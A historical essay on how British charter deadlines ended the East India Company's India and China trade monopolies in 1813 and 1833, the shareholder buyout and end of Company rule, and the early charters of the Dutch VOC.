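The Company negotiated from a weak position. Its lenders in India could choose to be repaid in London, and by the Company's own account in Hansard's *Petition from the East India Company*, they had drawn bills on it for £13.1 million since 1807. On 9 April 1812, the day the directors appointed a committee to settle the charter, the chairmen had to ask ministers for a £2.5 million loan. The directors were also divided. By Philips's count, thirteen supported the chairmen's conciliatory approach, while Charles Grant led seven who wanted to concede nothing.

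### Imports outside London

The Company sold Indian goods at public auction in London, and customs officers used the auction prices to calculate the duty. The directors argued that private sales in many ports would leave officers without a reliable price, and that ships returning to those ports would smuggle tea. Ministers at first agreed that imports should stay in London.

Merchants and manufacturers from the outports (ports other than London) and the industrial towns formed a joint delegation to lobby for opening the India trade. It took an office in Pall Mall and called on towns to petition Parliament. Philips counts more than 130 petitions by the end of 1812. In a petition recorded by Hansard in February 1813, merchants from Manchester and Salford said that the local population depended mainly on cotton manufacturing. Petitioners in another Hansard entry cited Napoleon's power on the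 Continent as a reason to open new markets in India and China.

Kumagai follows the campaign through the records of the Glasgow East India Association, which cotton manufacturers and West India merchants founded in March 1812. The Association relied on voluntary subscriptions, which it often struggled to collect. It spent about £1,779 in all, including £1,279 to send delegates to London and £304 on pamphlets and advertisements. On 10 April 1812 its delegates met the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, and left believing he might open imports if they could show that the outports would collect the duties securely. Glasgow promptly sent the chief magistrate of Port Glasgow, where customs officers collected duties on the city's trade, to London to give the details.

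On 27 April the government told the Company that it no longer thought imports should be confined to London. The shareholders passed a resolution expressing their "deep concern and surprise". In a letter of 24 December, Lord Buckinghamshire, who had succeeded Melville at the Board of Control, explained that ministers had revised their plan because of the importance attached to the merchants' representations. Kumagai treats this letter as proof that the lobbying worked. It is good evidence because it comes from the minister in charge and matches the sequence of meetings, although Buckinghamshire had a reason to present an unwelcome decision as a response to public demand.

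The change of minister from Melville to Buckinghamshire may also have mattered. Buckinghamshire had governed Madras in the 1790s, when the directors supported his superior against him, approved his recall and then quibbled over his pension. Philips thinks the negotiations turned decidedly against the Company once Buckinghamshire took over. Melville was still objecting to outport imports at a meeting with the delegation on 15 April, so he might have resisted for longer. But Perceval had already left the question open on 10 April, and the condition he set concerned customs collection, which the delegates then worked on.

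Provincial campaigners had been less effective in 1793, when they had no common programme, as Kumagai explains in *The Making of the 'Free Trade Nation'*. Exeter's cloth makers sold to the Company and wanted it to buy more of their finished goods, while Glasgow and Manchester mainly wanted protection from Indian cotton cloth. By 1812 the cotton towns had largely stopped asking for that protection and wanted access to Indian customers instead, a demand they could share with merchants in the ports.

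### London finance and the provinces

Kumagai wrote his thesis to test a theory by the historians P. J. Cain and A. G. Hopkins. They argue that British expansion overseas was directed by "gentlemanly capitalists", the landowners, bankers, merchants and professional men of London and the south-east who shared a social world with ministers. In their account, northern manufacturers had much less influence and got their way mainly when their interests coincided with the City's. They regard the Company as an old-fashioned part of this elite, and its decline as the elite's own reform of a corrupt system.

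London's merchants supported opening the India trade while they expected imports to keep coming through London. When the outports, the ports outside London, demanded a share of the import business, the merchants sided with the East India Company. In late April 1812 they petitioned the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, to keep imports in London, and on 9 May the City's Common Council called on citizens to defend the Company. Hansard also records a petition from the City to Parliament in February 1813. Ministers still sided with the outports on imports.

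The opening of exports fits Cain and Hopkins's account better. Kumagai accepts that private trading interests in London and Asia did more than the provinces to win it. The provinces also failed to open the China trade. They won the point on which they could answer the government's practical objection, a narrower victory than the "triumph over the gentlemanly capitalists" that Kumagai describes.

He also challenges the claim that provincial interests were too divided to be effective. The West India merchants on Glasgow's committee wanted to protect their own trade, even at the expense of trade with the East Indies, but they kept campaigning alongside the manufacturers. London was divided over exports and united only when its own ports and warehouses stood to lose business. The records of one city's association are not enough to confirm or refute a theory that covers three centuries, but they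 show that ministers were willing in 1812 to overrule the City on a question it cared about.

### War, prices and unrest

The historian Anthony Webster argued in 1990 that ministers opened the trade for their own economic reasons, and that neither London nor the provinces decided the outcome. Britain was fighting Napoleon while prices rose at home, and in his view ministers wanted cheap raw materials and a calmer population. Bogart summarises the related argument that inflation in 1812 made the government fear riots, and that it opened the trade to placate the manufacturing towns.

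Ministers had reason to worry. By February 1812, Luddites, workers who attacked machinery, had destroyed more than a thousand stocking frames in three Midland counties. Petitioners from Dudley linked the distress there to the price of food, and said employers had kept workers on hoping that American markets would reopen and the Company's monopoly would end.

Kumagai replies that this supposed government strategy was largely what the lobbyists were asking for. Webster emphasises the Board of Trade, whose vice-president, George Rose, intervened on 3 April 1812, but Kumagai found that the Glasgow lobbyists had put Rose and the Board's president on their mailing list days earlier. Rose wrote at the time that the whole subject was new to him. Ten days later he told the delegation that he had read everything it had sent and thought the India trade would be opened.

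This establishes contact, but it does not show that Glasgow's circular caused Rose to intervene. Ministers could read about broken machinery in the newspapers and might have feared unrest without the delegation's prompting. The effects of lobbying and fear of unrest are hard to separate, because an employer with idle workers and a minister afraid of riots could both want new markets.

Fear of unrest may explain why ministers gave way on imports so quickly in the spring of 1812, but the dates offer slight evidence that it explains less about why they wanted to open the trade in the first place. Dundas had proposed an open trade in 1808, before the worst of the unrest, although the war was already disrupting European markets. Pressure eased after 1812 as trade with Europe became easier, yet ministers still opened the India trade. In May 1813 Glasgow's secretary complained that the country showed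 much less zeal than a year earlier, and he feared a worse settlement if Parliament delayed.

### Customs revenue

Bogart offers a fiscal explanation, based on the customs duties the government collected on the Company's trade. Goods other than tea came mainly from India. The amounts below are two-year averages, and the figures for other goods are the total minus tea.

| Year | Government revenue | Customs on tea | Share of revenue | Customs on other goods | Share of revenue |
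|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | £17.8 million | £0.33 million | 1.9% | £0.71 million | 4.0% |
| 1799 | £29.4 million | £0.58 million | 2.0% | £0.86 million | 2.9% |
| 1810 | £66.8 million | £2.98 million | 4.5% | £0.14 million | 0.2% |

Part of the fall from 4.0 to 0.2 per cent happened because the government's other income grew, partly through the new income tax. If customs on these goods had stayed at their 1790 level, the share of revenue from them would still have fallen to about 1.1 per cent by 1810. The rest happened because the duties shrank by about four-fifths.

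These figures fit the settlement of 1813 well, because Parliament opened the trade that now yielded almost no duty and kept the monopoly in the one that yielded a great deal. But merchants pay customs whether or not they have a monopoly, and under the Act the same duties applied to the Company and to private traders. The monopoly's benefit to the Treasury was easier collection, through one importer at one port. By 1810 the government stood to lose little revenue if collection on Indian goods became less reliable. That made it safe to open the India trade, but it did not give ministers a reason to do so.

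The Company objected to outport imports partly because ships from India might carry smuggled tea, a product of the China trade. Customs officials told Parliament that smuggling would probably increase, though not faster than the trade itself. They recommended limiting the trade to major ports with proper facilities, such as Liverpool, Bristol and Glasgow.

### Perceval's assassination

On 11 May 1812 John Bellingham killed Perceval in the House of Commons. Lord Liverpool succeeded him as prime minister and called an election that autumn. Bogart argues that the assassination cost the Company valuable political connections just before Parliament decided its charter. About 51 of the Company's 89 members in the Commons (57 per cent) sided with the government in April 1812, but only about 24 of 87 (28 per cent) did in June 1813.

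Bogart finds support for this in the share price. Company shares fell by nearly 6.4 per cent relative to Bank of England shares between the end of May 1812 and the end of March 1813.

The price evidence is weak. The measurement begins almost three weeks after the killing, so it leaves out the immediate reaction. The ten months it covers also included a general election and renewed threats from Buckinghamshire. Philips reports that the Company's stock rose in the confusion after Perceval's death because Buckinghamshire was thinking of retiring. Investors seem to have cared more about who ran the Board of Control than about losing Perceval. The stock may have fallen later because they learned that Buckinghamshire would stay and that the government would not change its mind.

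Ministers had already decided to open the trade before Perceval was assassinated. He and Buckinghamshire had met the provincial delegation two days earlier, on 9 May. According to the minutes, Perceval said that he agreed with the letter of 27 April and that it expressed the government's views. He had not decided exactly which ports could receive ships from India, but they would certainly include the principal ports of England, Ireland and Scotland.

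The Company therefore lost the argument with Perceval even though it had strong connections to his government. Its roughly 51 members on the government side could not help much once the government itself wanted to open the trade, unless they were prepared to vote against their own leaders.

As the share of supporters among Company members fell to 28 per cent, the share siding with the opposition also fell, from 38 to 31 per cent, and the share in neither camp rose from 5 to 41 per cent. Many of the lost supporters had therefore not become opponents, and some may have been hard to classify in a new Parliament.

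Weaker connections could still have limited what the Company later won back. Robert Thornton, a director who led its negotiations, said it would be "madness" to go to the Commons without reaching an understanding with ministers. Philips thinks Thornton could count on no more than 45 members against the government. The opposition's leader in the Lords, Earl Grey, would not support the monopoly, whereas the opposition of 1781 had defended the Company against Lord North. But the Company's position did not get much worse after Perceval's death. Ministers had left the China trade undecided on 9 May, and the Company kept it the following year.

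### The China monopoly and the twenty-year term

In January 1813 Buckinghamshire told the directors that if they would not accept an open India trade, Parliament might find another way to govern India. The threat was somewhat credible, because notice on the existing privileges would run out in April 1814 and Liverpool had sketched a plan for government by the Crown. But carrying it out during a war would have been difficult and would have raised the old question of who should control appointments in India. After four days of talks, the government took its proposals to the Commons in March.

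Those proposals left the Company's monopoly of the China trade in place. Before the debates began, Buckinghamshire consulted Sir George Staunton, who had worked for the Company at the Chinese port of Canton. Staunton told him that the Company traded there with a small group of authorised Chinese merchants, the Hong, and warned that the Chinese government distrusted foreigners and would oppose any change. Philips says that this advice, and evidence that profits from China paid the Company's dividends and its expenses in Britain, convinced Buckinghamshire to keep the monopoly. But Dundas had already exempted China in 1808, and Buckinghamshire's letter of 24 December 1812 also kept the monopoly, so Staunton's advice more likely confirmed the government's position than created it.

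Ministers also depended on the Company to govern India, and its China profits helped to keep it solvent. A select committee had found that £1.6 million of those profits went to the Company's political branch between 1792 and 1800. These profits and the duties on tea gave the government financial reasons to leave the China trade as it was. Rose favoured opening it, and the provincial delegation argued for doing so, but they had no answer to these concerns as persuasive as their evidence on collecting customs on Indian imports.

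At the Commons hearings, the Company called about fifty witnesses in its defence, most of whom doubted that trade with India could grow much. CAPASIA's *Free Trade, the Abolition of Monopoly, and the Dissolution of East India Company Factories* describes the evidence of Richard Waike Cox, a former employee in Bengal. He argued that without its trading stations the Company could not efficiently send surplus Indian revenue to Britain, and that weavers who lost its orders would have to turn to farming. Cox also boasted that he had 1,500 weavers at his command, which gave some support to the free traders' complaint that the Company coerced its suppliers. Another witness, Colonel Munro, defended the monopoly but conceded that free trade would lower freight charges, and Glasgow's secretary thought Munro's evidence helped the free traders.

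When the Commons took up the resolutions on 31 May, a member named Bruce reviewed the Company's history back to Elizabeth I. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, he argued that every experiment with rival traders, from the licences of James I to the second company of 1698, had endangered the trade and ended with exclusive rights being restored. He did not mention how often the Company had paid to have them restored. His examples also came from a time when the Company was much weaker in India. By 1813 it had an army and a large territory there, so private merchants could no longer threaten its position in the same way.

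Several members were more troubled by the length of the new term. One said in the same debate that he might agree to renew the charter but still object to twenty years, the part of the plan he found most doubtful. George Canning, a former foreign secretary, gave notice of an amendment on how long the China monopoly should last. In another debate recorded by Hansard, a member proposed ten years for the charter and seven for the China monopoly, which he considered long enough to test the experiment. Glasgow's committee had already authorised its delegates to seek a term of seven or ten years for the China monopoly. In the Lords, Lord Grenville objected that it was absurd to settle India's future for so long in the middle of a great war.

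Grenville wanted to separate government from trade altogether and to choose Indian civil servants by public examination. Liverpool's ministry preferred to settle the question quickly and return to the war. Lord Castlereagh, who led for the government in the Commons, persuaded the provincial delegates not to call their own witnesses, and they agreed because they also feared delay. The bill received royal assent on 21 July 1813 and kept the twenty-year term. Glasgow's association soon lapsed, and its merchants did not organise against the remaining monopoly again until 1829.

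## The loss of the China trade in 1833 and the winding up of the Company

The East India Company's new term could end in April 1834, but only if Parliament gave three years' notice. On 15 April 1831 Charles Grant, the President of the Board of Control, asked the Commons to give it. His father, also named Charles Grant, was the director who had opposed any concession in 1812. According to Hansard, Grant proposed the notice as a matter of course and wanted to keep the question of renewal open. The resolution stated that the government would repay its debt of £1,207,559 15s., with any arrears, on 22 April 1834. The House ordered the Speaker to write to the Company on 22 April 1831, exactly three years earlier.

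The sum was exactly the same as in the notice of 1811. The government had evidently never repaid the debt, because it renewed the charter in 1813 instead. Three years was not long in the China trade, since a ship that left England in the summer of 1833 would not return until the end of 1834 or early 1835. Grant eventually advised the directors to send no more ships than those already under orders.

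### Grant's case against the monopoly

Grant presented the government's plan to the Commons on 13 June 1833. Under it, the Company would give up its trade but govern India for another twenty years. According to Hansard, when he explained why anything should change, he first said that Parliament had fixed a period for reviewing the system and therefore ought to review it.

Grant then argued that the Company's profits from the China trade were falling. Over the previous fifteen years, they had been £1.3 million in the first five, £830,000 in the next five and £565,000 in the last five. He did not make clear whether these were yearly averages or five-year totals. They were almost certainly averages, because the Company relied on its commerce to pay shareholders £630,000 a year and could not have done so on £565,000 over five years. If so, the China trade no longer earned enough to cover the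 dividend.

The Company's falling profits were a reason to open the China trade. Other merchants were still eager to enter it because private British merchants at Canton were doing very well.

| | 1813–14 | 1829–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's trade with China | 13.5 million | 11.6 million |
| Private merchants' trade at Canton | 9 million | 31 million |
| Company's share of the total | 60% | 27% |

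Hansard prints these amounts in pounds, but they were probably dollars. Sir George Staunton, who had advised ministers on China in 1813, told the House in a speech also recorded by Hansard that the private trade came to 25 million dollars a year and the Company's to 12 million. On his figures, the Company's share was about a third.

Much of the private trade was illegal in China. Grant described a "floating colony" of five or six ships, protected by the Chinese navy that was supposed to stop them. The merchants paid the commanders of the guard-ships one round sum rather than small secret bribes. When the emperor ordered an end to opium imports, the viceroy at Canton replied that this was impossible without exterminating all the foreigners, and recommended a duty on opium instead. Grant told this story to show that traders would find a way in. He thought the private merchants would eventually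 overpower the Company even if Parliament renewed its monopoly.

He objected to a company that both ruled and traded, partly because Indians could not help thinking that their rulers still governed for profit, although he believed this was no longer true. He also thought that because trade paid the dividend, shareholders had no particular reason to watch how the Company spent the taxes it collected in India, and that its governments in Madras and Bombay spent too freely.

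The same combination of roles caused trouble in China. Chinese officials knew that the company buying their tea had fought wars in Nepal and Burma, both on China's borders. Grant expected them to be less suspicious of an official who represented Britain and commanded no army nearby.

### How the opening of India changed the argument

Merchants and manufacturers began organising against the China monopoly in 1829, two years before Parliament gave notice. Kumagai follows their campaign in Glasgow, Liverpool and Manchester. Unlike in 1812, some London firms worked with the provincial lobbyists. He attributes the change to business ties that northern manufacturers and the London agency houses had formed since 1813. Parliament's first concession, in 1813, had therefore helped to create a stronger coalition against the China monopoly.

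Kumagai concludes that the provincial lobby had an undeniable influence on the outcome. Grant gave this view some support when he told the Commons that the nation had made up its mind, and that its opinion had formed over many years, particularly since the last renewal. Ministers have reason to present their policy as the will of the nation, but the period Grant described matches that of the campaign. The Reform Act of 1832 also made the Commons more sympathetic to the lobbyists by giving Manchester its own members. The monopoly was already in question before that reform, since the notice came in 1831, but the reform may have made renewal harder.

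Few members wanted to discuss the subject. When Staunton first tried to move his resolutions on China, a member asked for a count, and the House adjourned because fewer than forty were present. By then ministers and directors had settled most of the terms between themselves.

Both sides could also draw on nearly twenty years of open trade with India. According to Grant, almost none of the Company's civil servants in India still shared the directors' old fear of European settlers, though nearly all had a few years earlier. Some wanted conditions, in particular that settlers be subject to the same courts as Indians.

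The directors' doubts about Indian demand for European goods also looked weaker. Grant quoted Lord William Bentinck, the governor-general, who had written in 1829 that almost all Indians who could afford European comforts and luxuries increasingly wanted them. This evidence covered only a rich minority, and Bentinck was arguing for more European settlement.

Melville had wrongly predicted that the Company's capital would let it beat private traders in India. The Company had given up its India trade because profits fell. This made a monopoly harder to defend as efficient, since the Company had lost to private merchants in the one market where they could compete freely.

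Ministers still had to protect the revenue from tea. Staunton put it at between three and four million pounds a year, and said that no other tax of its size was so easy to collect. In 1813 this had been a strong reason to keep the monopoly. By 1833 Grant had another way to collect the tax. He proposed to divide tea into four or five classes and charge a fixed duty on each, as the United States had done, so that customs officers would not need to know the price of every chest. The Company's warehouses also held enough tea to supply the country for two years after the monopoly ended.

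### The buyout

The Company had lost the argument for its monopoly but still owned ships' cargoes, warehouses, tea and money, which it valued at £19 million. Grant thought its accounts were too complicated to be worth disputing and preferred a compromise. Hansard's entry for 17 June records the terms in the second of three resolutions that the Commons sent to the Lords. The Company would transfer all its assets to the Crown on behalf of India, and in return the Indian government would take over its debts and pay its shareholders from Indian taxes.

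The shareholders held £6 million of stock and would continue to receive their existing dividend of 10.5 per cent, or £630,000 a year. After forty years Parliament could redeem the dividend by paying £100 for every £5 5s. of annual income. Each £100 of stock brought in £10 10s. a year, so its owner would get £200, and redeeming the whole stock would cost £12 million.

To help pay for this, the parties agreed to set aside a fund that would grow at compound interest. The directors wanted it to reach the full redemption price by the end of the forty years, which they thought would require about £3 million at the start. Ministers refused to go above £2 million. To grow sixfold in that time, the fund had to earn about 4.6 per cent a year, more than British government stock usually paid. A £3 million fund would have needed only about 3.5 per cent.

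The exchange was attractive to the shareholders. Their dividend had depended on a trade that no longer covered it, and would now be paid from Indian taxes, with the fund as extra security. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, the promised payments were worth about £15 million in 1834. Whether the shareholders gained or lost on the capital therefore depended on how much of the £19 million would have survived an audit, and the compromise was designed to avoid an audit. They approved the terms by a very large majority.

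Sir Robert Peel interrupted Grant to ask whether Britain would be answerable for the payment. Grant assured him that it would not, and that the whole charge would fall on India's revenues. He considered this safe because India had raised about £22 million in 1828–29. But India also owed £40 million, and he expected a surplus of only about £150,000 in the first year of the new arrangement.

Indian taxpayers would pay the shareholders £25.2 million in dividends over forty years, in exchange for the Company's assets. Opening the China trade mostly benefited British merchants, manufacturers and tea drinkers, but Parliament asked none of them to contribute. The government and the Company could agree on the price fairly easily because neither had to pay it. Some shareholders were uncomfortable with this and used one of the amendments they proposed to object to putting the burden on the people of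 India, but the meeting voted it down.

Parliament enacted the bargain in the *Government of India Act, 1833*. From 22 April 1834 the Company held all its property in trust for the Crown, to be used for the government of India, and its only claim on that property for its own benefit was the dividend.

### Another twenty years of government

The Act left the Company's rule in place until 30 April 1854. Joseph Hume, a radical member, wanted an option to end it after ten years, on two years' notice, like the one ministers were planning for the Bank of England. In the debate of 12 July 1833, recorded in Hansard, he argued that nobody could hold the Company responsible for its use of power unless Parliament kept the term as short as efficient government allowed. James Silk Buckingham complained that the House was granting the Company a longer life than its own members could expect.

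Grant replied that men grew careless when they expected to lose office soon. His supporters added that the last two or three years of any term were spent arguing about renewal, so a ten-year term would really be seven. His brother Robert said he would have accepted having no fixed term at all, because officials put off improvements when they knew a review was coming.

Charles Wynn, a former President of the Board of Control, also wanted to drop the fixed term, but for the opposite reason. He proposed letting either side end the arrangement by giving notice, because he thought Parliament should reconsider India much more often than every twenty years.

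Ministers also claimed that the buyout had solved the problem of incentives, since shareholders would want India well governed now that their dividend came from Indian revenue. This was only partly convincing, because a fixed dividend gave shareholders a reason to keep India solvent but would not rise if India prospered. George Young, a member who supported Hume, pointed out that the dividend was secure whether the term was ten years or twenty.

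Thomas Macaulay, speaking for the government, admitted that the twenty-year term had been the Company's proposal. He thought it was safe because a badly governed India would run out of money, and the Company would then have to come to Parliament for help, as it had before the interventions of 1773 and 1784. In effect he was relying on a crisis, rather than the date Hume wanted, to bring the Company back to Parliament. The House rejected Hume's amendment by 77 votes to 26.

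The term was less binding than it looked, because in the same Act Parliament reserved the power to make any law for India, as if the Act had never passed.

### Who would answer for the merchants at Canton

Britain had no treaty with China and no consul there, so the Company's officers at Canton had in practice represented British interests. They bought so much tea that they could put pressure on local officials by threatening to stop buying. Staunton believed this pressure was the only check on the officials, whom he considered corrupt and arbitrary, and that merchants pursuing separate interests could never have applied it.

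Chinese officials also found the Company useful. In a petition that Grant read to the Commons, Canton's authorised Hong merchants wrote to the viceroy in January 1831 about rumours that the Company might be dissolved. The merchants asked whether Britain would still send a chief to manage its traders and ships. If it did not, and some foolish sailor or trader broke Chinese law, "who will be responsible?" They feared that bystanders would be held responsible instead. The viceroy told them to have the Company's chief write home and say that Britain must appoint a successor "who understands the business".

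Grant took this as proof that the Chinese authorities were ready for the change, but they were ready only for a new manager of trade. The Company's chief had influence over British merchants and bought a great deal of tea. A royal official would buy none, and might expect the viceroy to treat him as the representative of an equal power.

Staunton wanted Britain to negotiate a treaty with China first. He warned in his resolutions that British officials appointed at Canton without China's prior consent would be of little use and might compromise the dignity of the Crown. If China refused to negotiate, he would have moved the trade to an island off the coast. He also proposed a British naval court, because British subjects had refused for forty-nine years to submit to Chinese law in cases of homicide, and each refusal stopped the trade. The House rejected his resolutions without a vote.

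Grant opposed asking for a treaty, saying that earlier embassies had failed and that another would alarm the Chinese just before the change. But he agreed that the Company's successor would have a difficult job, and told the House that it would be "next to madness" not to give him great powers.

The *China Trade Act, 1833* let the king appoint up to three superintendents to protect and promote British trade. They could not trade or accept gifts, and a duty on ships' tonnage would pay for them, according to an abstract in Historical Laws of Hong Kong Online. In December the government issued an order under the Act, printed in The Gazette, creating a court for offences by British subjects in China and within a hundred miles of its coast. Parliament had adopted the court Staunton had proposed, but not his proposal for a treaty before any officials went out.

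At the bill's third reading, Sir Robert Inglis doubted whether the Chinese government would recognise the superintendents and said that Britain should have consulted it first. Hume saw no danger of a collision. When another member asked whether the superintendents would interfere with the opium trade, Lord Althorp, who led for the government in the Commons, replied only that they would not interfere with any trade except that of British subjects (Hansard). His reply did not settle the question, because British subjects were selling the opium.

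Inglis was proved right within a year. Lord Napier, the first chief superintendent, reached Canton in July 1834 and tried to write directly to the viceroy instead of going through the Hong merchants. The viceroy refused his letter and stopped British trade. Two British warships exchanged fire with Chinese forts before Napier withdrew to Macao, where he died in October.

His successors were more cautious, but they had little control over the growing number of private merchants. In March 1839 the emperor's commissioner, Lin Zexu, confined the foreign merchants at Canton to their quarters until they gave up their opium. Charles Elliot, then chief superintendent, ordered the British merchants to surrender about 20,000 chests to him and promised that the Crown would compensate them. Britain went to war later that year and demanded that China pay for the opium.

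Explanations that link the war to the end of the monopoly usually rest on this change in who represented Britain. The Company could treat a stoppage of trade as a commercial dispute and disown private smugglers. But when a royal official took responsibility for the opium, the dispute over smuggled goods became one between governments.

The connection is real but easy to overstate. Opium smuggling was already large before 1834, and the Company was deeply involved, because its government in India kept a monopoly of opium there and sold the drug to the merchants who took it to China. The emperor's decision to suppress opium would have caused a serious conflict whoever represented Britain at Canton. Grant had also pointed out that the Company's officers sometimes spoke for all British subjects there and sometimes claimed they could not control them. So the Hong merchants' question had no very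 good answer even before the Company left. Parliament then ended the Company's role, which had been a partial answer, without getting China's agreement to a replacement.

### The end of Company rule

Parliament had to decide again by April 1854 how India would be governed. *An Act to provide for the Government of India*, passed in August 1853, left the Company in charge "until Parliament shall otherwise provide". For the first time since the Company acquired its Indian territories, its rule had no set date for expiry or review.

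Parliament also weakened the shareholders' control. It cut the number of directors to eighteen, of whom the Crown would appoint three at first and eventually six. The Crown's appointees needed at least ten years' service in India, and the shareholders could not remove them. Each new director swore to govern India "in trust for the Crown". According to *The Government of India*, the Act also ended the directors' right to fill posts in the Company's civil service and opened those posts to competitive examination.

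In 1857 soldiers in the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and the rebellion spread across much of northern India. Parliament ended Company rule on 2 August 1858 with *An Act for the better Government of India*, less than five years after it had continued that rule indefinitely. The Crown took over the territories and revenues, and a Secretary of State took over the powers of the directors and the Board of Control.

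Parliament kept much of the old system. The Company's office staff in London became the Secretary of State's staff. The directors chose seven of the fifteen members of a new Council of India from current and former directors, and most of the council had to have spent ten years in India. The Crown could remove members only if both Houses of Parliament asked it to, which partly answered the old fear that ministers would use India to reward their friends.

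The rebellion ended Company rule, not an expiry date. Parliament reviewed that rule at the end of a term in 1793, 1813, 1833 and 1853, and each time continued it but reduced the Company's power. The expiry dates had much more effect on trade. Parliament took away a monopoly in 1813 and again in 1833, both times at the end of a term, after giving notice, and when merchants were organised and ready to take over.

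The best explanation for the difference is that the Company was easier to replace in trade than in government. By 1833 private merchants already carried most of the British trade at Canton. In India the only obvious replacement was the Crown, and the Irish leader Daniel O'Connell said in the debate on the twenty-year term that the main difficulty was the immense patronage a transfer would give ministers. The rebellion made Company rule look more dangerous than giving ministers that patronage.

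It is less certain that the dates caused the monopolies to end. Opinion was moving towards free trade, and a Parliament without a deadline might have opened the China trade anyway, perhaps earlier. But the fixed term meant somebody had to make the case for continuing the monopoly in 1833, and Grant cited that term as the first reason for considering the question at all.

The Act of 1853 set no end date for the Company's rule, but this probably made little difference in 1858. Parliament had intervened in the middle of a term before, and after a rebellion on that scale it would hardly have waited until 1874, when another twenty-year term would have ended. The open-ended grant did spare Parliament any argument that it was breaking a bargain with the Company.

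### Paying off the shareholders

The Company survived the loss of India because it still had a dividend to distribute. Under the terms of 1833, the shareholders could have demanded their £12 million once the Company stopped governing. They evidently did not, since India was still paying the full annual dividend of £630,000 in 1873. That was a return of 5.25 per cent on the £12 million, at a time when the Indian government could borrow at 4 per cent, so shareholders had little reason to ask for their money early.

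Parliament had good reason to pay off the stockholders as soon as it could. On 26 March 1873 the Commons ordered the Speaker to notify the Company that Parliament would redeem the dividend on 30 April 1874 (Hansard). This time the law required only twelve months' notice.

The fund that ministers had limited to £2 million in 1833 had grown to about £7.5 million, according to the India minister Mountstuart Grant Duff in Hansard. It had earned roughly 3.4 per cent a year, well short of the 4.6 per cent it needed. At the same rate, the £3 million the directors had asked for would have grown to about £11.3 million and covered nearly the whole cost. Instead, the government had to borrow more than £4.5 million on the security of Indian revenues.

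The shareholders objected to handing over the fund before they were paid, and ministers accepted an amendment that met most of their complaint (Hansard). The Company also asked to have a lawyer argue its case in the House of Lords. The Duke of Argyll, the Secretary of State for India, called the Company "the shadow of a shade" and replied that it had no standing because it had stopped being a commercial company forty years earlier (Hansard).

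Parliament passed the *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* that May, and the Company ceased to exist on 1 June 1874. Indian taxpayers then no longer paid the dividend of £630,000 a year, but they owed about £180,000 a year in interest on the new loan.

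## The Dutch East India Company, 1602 to 1799

The Dutch East India Company, known as the VOC from its Dutch initials, traded for almost two hundred years under charters with fixed expiry dates. The monopoly would end at each expiry unless the States General, the assembly of the seven Dutch provinces, renewed the charter. The States General kept renewing it, and the charter ended only after the company had become insolvent and the state had taken over its management.

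### The charter of 1602

From 1595 Dutch merchants sent ships to Asia through small companies that raised money for a single voyage and repaid it, with any profit, when the ships returned. Fierce competition between the companies raised prices in Asia and lowered them at home. The Dutch were also fighting for independence from the king of Spain, who ruled Portugal too, and the government disliked having many small companies because they were little use against his empire in Asia. Johan van Oldenbarnevelt, the Dutch Republic's leading official, began pressing for a merger in 1597, according to *An Admiralty for Asia* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2010).

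The States General chartered the merged company on 20 March 1602. *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (Reynders and Gerritsen, 2009) gives the terms in English. For twenty-one years, nobody else could sail from the Republic east of the Cape of Good Hope or through the Straits of Magellan, under penalty of losing ship and cargo. The company could build forts, keep soldiers, appoint governors and make agreements with Asian rulers in the name of the States General.

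In return, the company owed a fee of 25,000 guilders, about 0.4 per cent of the 6.4 million guilders that the public subscribed. The States General left the fee in the business as an investment. The government cared much less about the fee than about having a company strong enough to fight.

Investors committed their money for ten years, less than half the length of the monopoly. In 1612 the directors had to present general accounts in public, after which anyone could withdraw their capital and the company would invite new subscriptions for the second decade. The company therefore had to satisfy its investors halfway through the term, when the States General had no decision to make. If most investors had left and nobody had replaced them, the company would have kept its legal monopoly but lacked the money to use it.

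### The missing accounts of 1612

The admiral of an early fleet carried secret orders, which he could open only after passing the Cape, to attack the Spanish and Portuguese. The fighting went well beyond what investors had expected. Forts and soldiers used up money that might have gone into trade, and the company paid no dividend before 1610. Gelderblom and colleagues report that in 1608 one of its admirals advised his successor not to combine business with war. The directors agreed and gave war priority over trade.

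This suited the States General, because private investors were paying for much of an overseas war. The state began paying the company an annual subsidy of 20,000 guilders in 1609 and had raised it to 300,000 by 1615, but even the larger sum was less than 5 per cent of the capital that investors had put in. English rulers usually demanded money from their companies instead of subsidising them.

Isaac le Maire, a former director and one of the largest shareholders, wanted the promised accounts. De Jongh (2010), in *Shareholder Activism at the Dutch East India Company 1622*, describes how Le Maire petitioned Van Oldenbarnevelt in January 1609, complaining that the company sent out too few ships and made poor use of its monopoly. When the petition failed, he and some partners sold shares they did not own for later delivery, hoping to buy them at a lower price before then. The share price fell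 from 212 per cent of face value in 1607 to 126 per cent in 1609. Le Maire hoped it would fall below 100, so that investors would ask for their money back in 1612 and force the company to liquidate. He was not a neutral critic, since he had held secret talks with the French king about a rival company. The province of Holland banned the sale of shares that the seller did not own.

By 1610 the directors were asking the States General to excuse them from presenting the accounts, because they feared that investors would withdraw. The States General resisted at first. It wanted full accounts for the first ten years, annual accounts after that, and shareholders' representatives at board meetings. But the directors did not produce the accounts when they were due in April 1612. In November 1613 the States General let the company carry on without them, which Gelderblom and colleagues call a flagrant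 breach of the charter.

The directors argued that open accounts would help the company's enemies and competitors, and that the company could not pay investors out of long-term investments. They also said that anyone who wanted to leave could sell his shares. Selling did let an individual shareholder leave, but unlike a withdrawal, it left the capital under the directors' control.

The decision made the company's capital permanent, a valuable change since the English East India Company did not have permanent capital until 1657. The directors also kept their posts without having to disclose their accounts, and the state kept a company it could use for war. Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker (2013) argue in *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* that the company's novel legal form came mostly from piecemeal repairs like this one and owed little to foresight.

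By 1612 shareholders had received dividends totalling 162.5 per cent of face value, though the company paid much of this in spices at inflated prices. The total equals the original investment plus 6.25 per cent interest for ten years, and Gelderblom and colleagues suspect that the directors chose it so they could claim to owe nothing more. De Jongh puts dividends over the whole of the first charter at about 7.5 per cent a year, a modest return on money that investors could no longer withdraw. Short-term interest rates fell from about 8 to 5.5 per cent over the same period.

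### The shareholders' revolt of 1622

The charter was due to expire at the end of 1622. The directors asked for another fifty years, though they had still not presented any accounts. The company had paid no dividend since 1620, and its share price had fallen from 250 to 165 per cent of face value in two years. A group of shareholders with nearly 40 per cent of the capital began a public campaign against the directors.

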